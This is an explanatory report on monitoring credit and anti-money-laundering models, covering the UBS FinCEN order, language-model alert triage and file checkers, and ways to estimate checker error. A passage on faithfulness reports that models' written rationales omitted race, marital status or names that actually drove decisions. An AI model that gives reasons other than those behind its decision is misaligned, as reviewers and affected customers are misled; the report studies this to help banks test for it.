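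If a band has no live cases, the result depends on how the software handles zeros. The formula contains the logarithm of the live share, so an empty band makes PSI infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues note. Potgieter and colleagues write the formula so that it skips empty bands. If one of five equal bands empties, that version gives a PSI of 0.045 and no alarm, although the band was expected to hold a fifth of the cases. A lender can avoid both problems by treating an empty band as if it held half a case. In the same example, with 1,000 live cases, PSI is then 1.24.

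The treatment of blank fields also affects PSI. Suppose the share of applications with the income field left blank rises from 1% to 30%. If the software leaves out blanks before calculating PSI, and the remaining incomes are distributed as before, PSI is zero. If blanks have their own band, PSI is about 1.09.

Completeness checks deal with these faults more directly. Each day, the bank compares the number and total value of records in the source system with those that reached the model. If the payment system processed 100,000 transfers and the monitoring system received 95,000, somebody has to account for the other 5,000. The bank also sets a limit on the share of blanks in each important field, and sends any record the system can't process to an exception queue for staff to resolve.

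### The gaps at UBS

UBS Financial Services, the US brokerage whose spreadsheet had undercounted foreign currency wires, had several of these faults. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the basis for the $125 million fine, found that over more than four years the firm failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 such wires, worth over $10.5 billion in total.

FinCEN had already fined UBS $14.5 million in 2018, partly for poor monitoring of the same kind of wire. UBS told the agency it expected a new automated system by mid-2019, but did not launch one until March 2021. In the meantime, it monitored wires from commodities accounts with a manual report. Staff took a dozen steps to query four systems and paste the results into a spreadsheet, at best once a quarter. In one run, nearly half the records had no valid account number.

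The two-year undercount affected a rule meant to flag households that sent or received more than $300,000 in foreign currency within a month.

The new system had faults of its own. In early 2022, UBS examined one month of data and found that more than 5% of foreign currency wires had never reached the system. Roughly another 12% lacked information about the other party. The main faults, and a check that could have exposed each one, were:

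| Fault | Effect | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet undercounted household totals | Hundreds of transactions raised no alert | Recalculate some totals from the original records |
| UBS connected the new system to a partial data feed instead of the complete end-of-day one | Some wires never reached the system | Compare daily counts and values with the payment system |
| Payment staff changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD" | Wires with the new label never reached the system | List every record with an unfamiliar label |
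| The rule for matching wires to the other party's details failed on small differences, such as a rounded exchange rate | Wires arrived without those details | Set a limit on the share of blanks |

UBS produced monthly reports on the new model's performance, but none identified a problem. According to FinCEN, this was because no group at UBS was responsible for tracing the wire data back to their source. Comparing new inputs with those from the system's launch would probably not have revealed the problem either, because the feed had been incomplete from the start.

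UBS had no exception queue, which according to FinCEN would have detected wires that the system didn't monitor or that lacked critical data. But a queue can list only the records that reach it, so the bank also needs to compare its totals with the payment system's to find wires that were never in the feed.

In a sample of outgoing wires, nearly 20% had no recipient address, and UBS's consultant found that the firm had often failed to ask customers for one. Comparing the two systems would not reveal these gaps, because the address was missing from both.

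UBS recognised the data problems only in 2022, after questions from FinCEN and other regulators. It filed dozens of suspicious activity reports years late, covering hundreds of transactions. For one incoming wire, so much time had passed that UBS could no longer identify the sender. Under the order, a consultant must trace the data for the firm's other products to find out whether their monitoring had similar gaps.

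## Language models that decide or check compliance cases

Credit scores and monitoring rules work on numbers and labels, and until recently a person had to read everything else in a file. Language models can now read it too. Banks use them to gather evidence on alerts, propose how to resolve them, write the reasons, and check files that people or other models have completed. The US guidance on models excludes language models, so banks have to devise their own tests.

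### From an alert to a written decision

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, describe a system for money-laundering alerts. It would handle the earlier smurfing alert like this:

1. Software collects the week's transactions, the customer's details, the rule that raised the alert, the bank's policy and similar past cases. Each item gets an identifier.
2. The model proposes to dismiss the alert, keep monitoring the customer or escalate.
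3. It writes a rationale that cites an item for each claim and lists contradicting or missing evidence separately.
4. A program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match. If they don't, the model tries again.
5. The system removes or changes a key piece of evidence and checks whether the decision and rationale change accordingly.

The main test data were 20,000 artificial alerts modelled on records from the Danish bank Spar Nord, with the latest fifth held back for testing:

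| System | Share of escalated alerts that were suspicious | Share of suspicious alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% |
| Boosted trees | 42% | 66% |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 73% |
| Full system | 53% | 75% |

Without the retrieved evidence, the language model did worse than boosted trees. Even the full system failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, so a bank would take a considerable risk by letting it close alerts on its own.

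Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of authority: a system can just retrieve evidence, recommend a disposition, close or escalate an alert once a person approves, or act alone. The bank needs more evidence about the system at each higher level, even if the model stays the same. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes agents already used for identity checks on a US consumer credit product, where each case ends in a pass, a referral or a rejection. The earlier process, which combined manual work and fixed rules, handled about 100 cases a day and typically took two to three days per case.

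### AutoQA and a loan checker at Erste Bank

A large UK financial institution uses *AutoQA* for quality assurance of completed customer due diligence files. Due diligence establishes who a business customer is and what risk it poses. Analysts used to spend hours comparing each complex onboarding decision with regulations and the bank's policies. They are still involved, but AutoQA now divides the review into steps and gives an outcome and a short justification for each. Fixed rules do some of the checking, and a language model handles specific points that need interpretation. For example, a rule could check whether a passport has expired, while the language model could judge whether a customer's expected payments fit its stated business. The bank keeps numbered versions of the checks and can reuse them for other products.

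On real cases, AutoQA's results matched human judgment more than 85% of the time, and using it cut review time by 55%. The agreement rate doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, and it can be high just because exceptions are rare, as it can between two human reviewers. If people found exceptions in 30 of 1,000 files and the checker's results differed from theirs on 150, the checker must have flagged at least 120 files that people passed.

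*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a similar tool in more detail. The tool is a prototype for corporate loans at Erste Bank in Austria. A language model first reads the 90 paragraphs of the lending policy and turns those that concern the content of an application into structured rules. Staff can correct these rules before anyone uses them. Five runs produced 34 to 36 rules each, and every run included all 16 rules that an expert considered critical.

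The model then compares each application with one rule at a time. It classifies the application as compliant, non-compliant, needing a documented policy exception, lacking information or requiring manual review. Voboril tested 36 rules on 11 applications, a total of 396 checks. The model found no problem in 290 of them. The other 106 average almost ten per application, though several can concern the same problem.

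The tool flagged 11 of 13 known policy exceptions. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be from 55% to 98%. In one of the two misses, the file listed covenants (conditions the borrower must keep to) from an earlier loan, and the model failed to identify which loan they belonged to. In the other, it detected the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already disclosed the exception. The tool also found exceptions that people had overlooked, such as missing collateral. It raised some false alarms, but their rate is unknown because Voboril reviewed only selected findings with an expert.

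### Rules with exceptions to exceptions

Fixed rules are most useful where a policy has several layers. For example, a policy might require a company to document its owners unless it is listed on a stock exchange, but the exemption does not apply if the exchange is in a high-risk country. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested eight language models on 225 scenarios, many with nested exceptions like this. The rules came from UK immigration, an invented law on spacecraft and an insurance policy written for the test.

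In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly. Simpson and colleagues reran each of the seven failures ten times, and the model was wrong in all 70 attempts, so asking again or taking a majority vote would not have helped. A prompt that addressed the fault reduced wrong refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrong approvals. By April, most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.

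Simpson and colleagues propose having a language model write the rules once, people check them, and ordinary software apply them. Their company makes such software. The software's perfect score on the 225 scenarios is weak evidence, because the rules it applied already defined the right answers. Better evidence comes from 949 cases in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, where the software was significantly more accurate than three leading language models. The approach lets experts review the difficult interpretation before it affects customers, but any mistake they miss will affect every file.

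### Agents on mortgage files and stolen funds

Many questions about a file can't be answered by a fixed rule. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 188 mortgage cases, built from artificial bank statements and 47 questions that loan staff had asked a real chatbot. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 80.8%. It scored 97% on yes-or-no questions but only 72% when it had to list transactions, such as all large deposits. It included at least one wrong transaction in 37% of its lists but never left out a right one. When the researchers kept only the transactions it was most confident about, its overall score rose to 83.6%.

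The opposite failure, missing relevant transfers, is harder for a reviewer to notice. In *AMLBench*, Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-6 Astra a few known transfers from each of 24 real cryptocurrency cases and asked it to trace the rest of the money. On average, 81% of the transfers it submitted belonged to the case, and it found 60% of the relevant transfers. In each of the three largest cases, more than 85% of its submissions were right, but it found less than 2% of the relevant transfers. For the theft from the exchange Bybit, it submitted 2,085 transfers out of a possible 199,518. An analyst who checked only the submitted transfers would find few mistakes and could easily conclude that the investigation was good.

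The agent had at most 50 rounds of queries per case, so a longer run might have found more. Some omissions were also harmless. In one case, the agent saw but left out 193 relevant transfers, 192 of which had moved no money.

### Checking the checker

When a model checks every file, the bank knows the checker's exception rate exactly. It still needs a human sample to find out how often the checker is wrong. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) sets out an estimator that combines the two:

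estimated exception rate = F/N + (1/n) × Σ (hⱼ − fⱼ)

The checker flags F of all N files, and people review a random sample of n. For each sampled file j, hⱼ is 1 if people find an exception and 0 if they don't, and fⱼ is 1 if the checker flagged the file and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the checker flags 1,500 of 50,000 files, or 3%, and people review 1,000 files:

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
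|---|---|---|---|
| People find an exception | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| People find none | 8 | 950 | 958 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The average difference is (20 − 8)/1,000, or 1.2 percentage points, so the estimate is 3% + 1.2% = 4.2%, or 2,100 files. If staff reviewed only the 1,500 flagged files, they would find about 1,100 exceptions and miss the other 1,000.

In this example the checker flags 3% of the sample, the same as its overall rate, so the estimate equals the 4.2% that people found. If a sample happened to contain too many flagged files, people would probably find too many exceptions in it. The formula corrects for that by subtracting the surplus share of flagged files.

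The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the human sample. If people and the checker disagree on a share D of the files and the average difference is d, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √[(D − d²)/n]

Here D is 2.8%, so the margin is one percentage point and the true rate is probably between 3.2% and 5.2%. The human sample alone would have a margin of 1.2 points. Without the checker, people would have to review about 1,440 files instead of 1,000 to get the same one-point margin. Halving that margin would take four times as many human reviews, and running the checker on more files would not help.

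A checker that often disagrees with people can make the estimate less precise. If the disagreement counts in the table were 30 and 18 instead of 20 and 8, the difference would still be 1.2 points, but the margin would grow to 1.4 points, more than without the checker. If the checker disagreed with people on 15% of files, the margin would exceed two points. *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) describes a refinement that weights the checker by how informative it is. In large samples, this makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human sample alone.

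The bank can use the estimator without knowing the checker's sensitivity or specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimator is right on average for any sample size if the human findings are correct. Reviewers should therefore decide without seeing the checker's verdict, and the bank still has to measure the reviewers' errors.

### When the decider and the checker make the same mistakes

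If a bank replaces the human reviewers of this sample with a second language model, any file that both models wrongly pass will show a difference of zero, and the estimate will come out too low. The same problem arises when one model closes alerts and another reviews the closures.

If two models are each wrong on 5% of 50,000 files and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 125 files. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models that judged other models' answers. With that correlation, both would be wrong on about 620 files, and the bank would see only that the models agreed on them.

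Choosing a model from another vendor may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared substantially more errors, but in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Different kinds of models may also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for making decisions. Possible causes include similar training and conventions that the instructions leave unstated, but the experiment couldn't separate them.

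Simpson and colleagues saw the same thing on a small scale. In a harder set of 20 insurance scenarios, three of the four language model set-ups each failed on just one scenario, the same one for all three.

Running one model twice gives even less protection. Toles and colleagues asked each question about two different sets of documents for which the right answer was the same. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to be wrong on the second set when it had been wrong on the first as when it had been right. Most of its mistakes therefore came from lasting misunderstandings, such as the belief that all wire transfers are international.

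### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A SHAP explanation comes from running the model on altered inputs, whereas a language model's rationale is more text from the same model and need not mention the facts that changed the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such rationales help predict how a model will behave, but it includes a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person from White to Black and from never married to divorced, the prediction reversed, even though the occupation stayed the same. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

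Something similar could easily happen in compliance work. Toles and colleagues added deposits to bank statements and asked the models which ones could have come from abroad. The deposits were otherwise alike, but the models picked 16% of those with English names and 74% of those with non-English names. An analyst who reads "unexplained foreign deposit" in a rationale may take it as a fact about the payment when the model based it only on a name.

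A model can cite real evidence without basing its decision on it. In the test by Torres and colleagues, 96% of the citations from the version with retrieved evidence pointed to real items. The researchers also removed an important item and checked whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its decision or reasons. The same version scored only 0.57 out of 1 on this check, compared with 0.39 for the language model alone and 0.76 for the full system, which has an advantage because it runs such tests on its own answers. A bank can test a sample of files the same way, by swapping names or removing documents and then reading what the model writes.

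### Monitoring text and changes by the vendor

PSI needs inputs that fit into bands, but a due diligence file is mostly prose. A bank can describe each file by a few categories, such as its language and the customer's type of business, and compare the share of files in each category as before. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) reports on a system that monitors structured descriptions instead of the texts, in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

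*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) adds measures for models that choose from a fixed list of decisions:

- **Distance from familiar texts.** The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts have similar numbers. The software measures how far a new text is from the closest ones in a reference set.
- **Uncertainty.** It records how evenly the model divides probability between the possible decisions.
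- **Format.** It records how much probability the model gives to valid answers. A low figure means that the model would rather write something else.
- **Consistency.** It lists the options in a different order and checks whether the decision changes.

The software also compares the mix of the last 50 decisions with the normal mix. A checker that normally flags 3% of files would flag one or two in 50, so a bank would need a longer window to notice a doubling of that rate. Checking the mix can reveal a fault that isn't visible in average accuracy. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes a language model that classed 81% of credit applicants as risky when only half were.

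Input measures can't detect a change in the model itself. A bank that rents a language model usually reaches it over the internet, and the vendor can alter it without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent the same short prompt to rented models every hour and compared the probabilities they gave to possible next words. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 model services from seven providers. This is a cheap way to detect that something has changed, but it doesn't show whether decisions have become better or worse.

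To find that out, the bank can keep a set of files with known answers and regularly rerun the model on them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends blocking an update that fails such tests until someone has reviewed it. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) proposes a fuller procedure for systems that handle fraud and money-laundering cases. Investigators decide the right answers, and the new version is scored by fixed checks and several model judges, with monitoring continuing after launch. The model judges may make the same errors as the new version, so the investigators' answers matter most.

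A fixed set of files also goes out of date as customers and criminals change. At Netflix, language models check hundreds of thousands of short explanations of film recommendations each week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rate about 300 new explanations a week. When their agreement with the models falls too far, the company revises the models' instructions and has a person review the new version. If agreement is normally 95%, a sample of 300 measures it to within about 2.5 percentage points. A bank could also use a weekly sample like this to keep the correction in the combined estimate up to date.

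### Different results from the same file

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, ran a financial research agent seven times on 18 questions with identical settings. The agent comes with a public benchmark and is not a system that a bank has deployed. In each run, it met between 105 and 123 of the 149 marking criteria. From one run to the next, between 15 and 28 criteria changed from pass to fail or the reverse. A bank that tests its system once before an update and once after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the update. It should first run the old version several times to see how much the results vary.

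Language models can also decide the same compliance case differently when they are run again. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model repeated its decision every time on 41 of 50 compliance cases, but used its tools in the same order on only 22. A Qwen model repeated both its decision and its tool order on all 50. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) tested 13 models and found that performance fell by up to 20% when an agent had to succeed on every repeated attempt. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) suggests ignoring differences in wording and counting two outputs as different if they cite different sources or contain different numbers.

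A bank that can't reproduce a decision may be unable to justify it later, although reproducing a decision doesn't make it right. In one of Han's experiments, retraining a credit model moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, but that was enough to cross the cut-off, so the new model could not be used to reproduce or explain the original refusal. Han also warns that fixing the version of a rented model does not preserve everything around it. The bank therefore has to save the file, the instructions, the results from each tool and the model's full output when it makes the decision.
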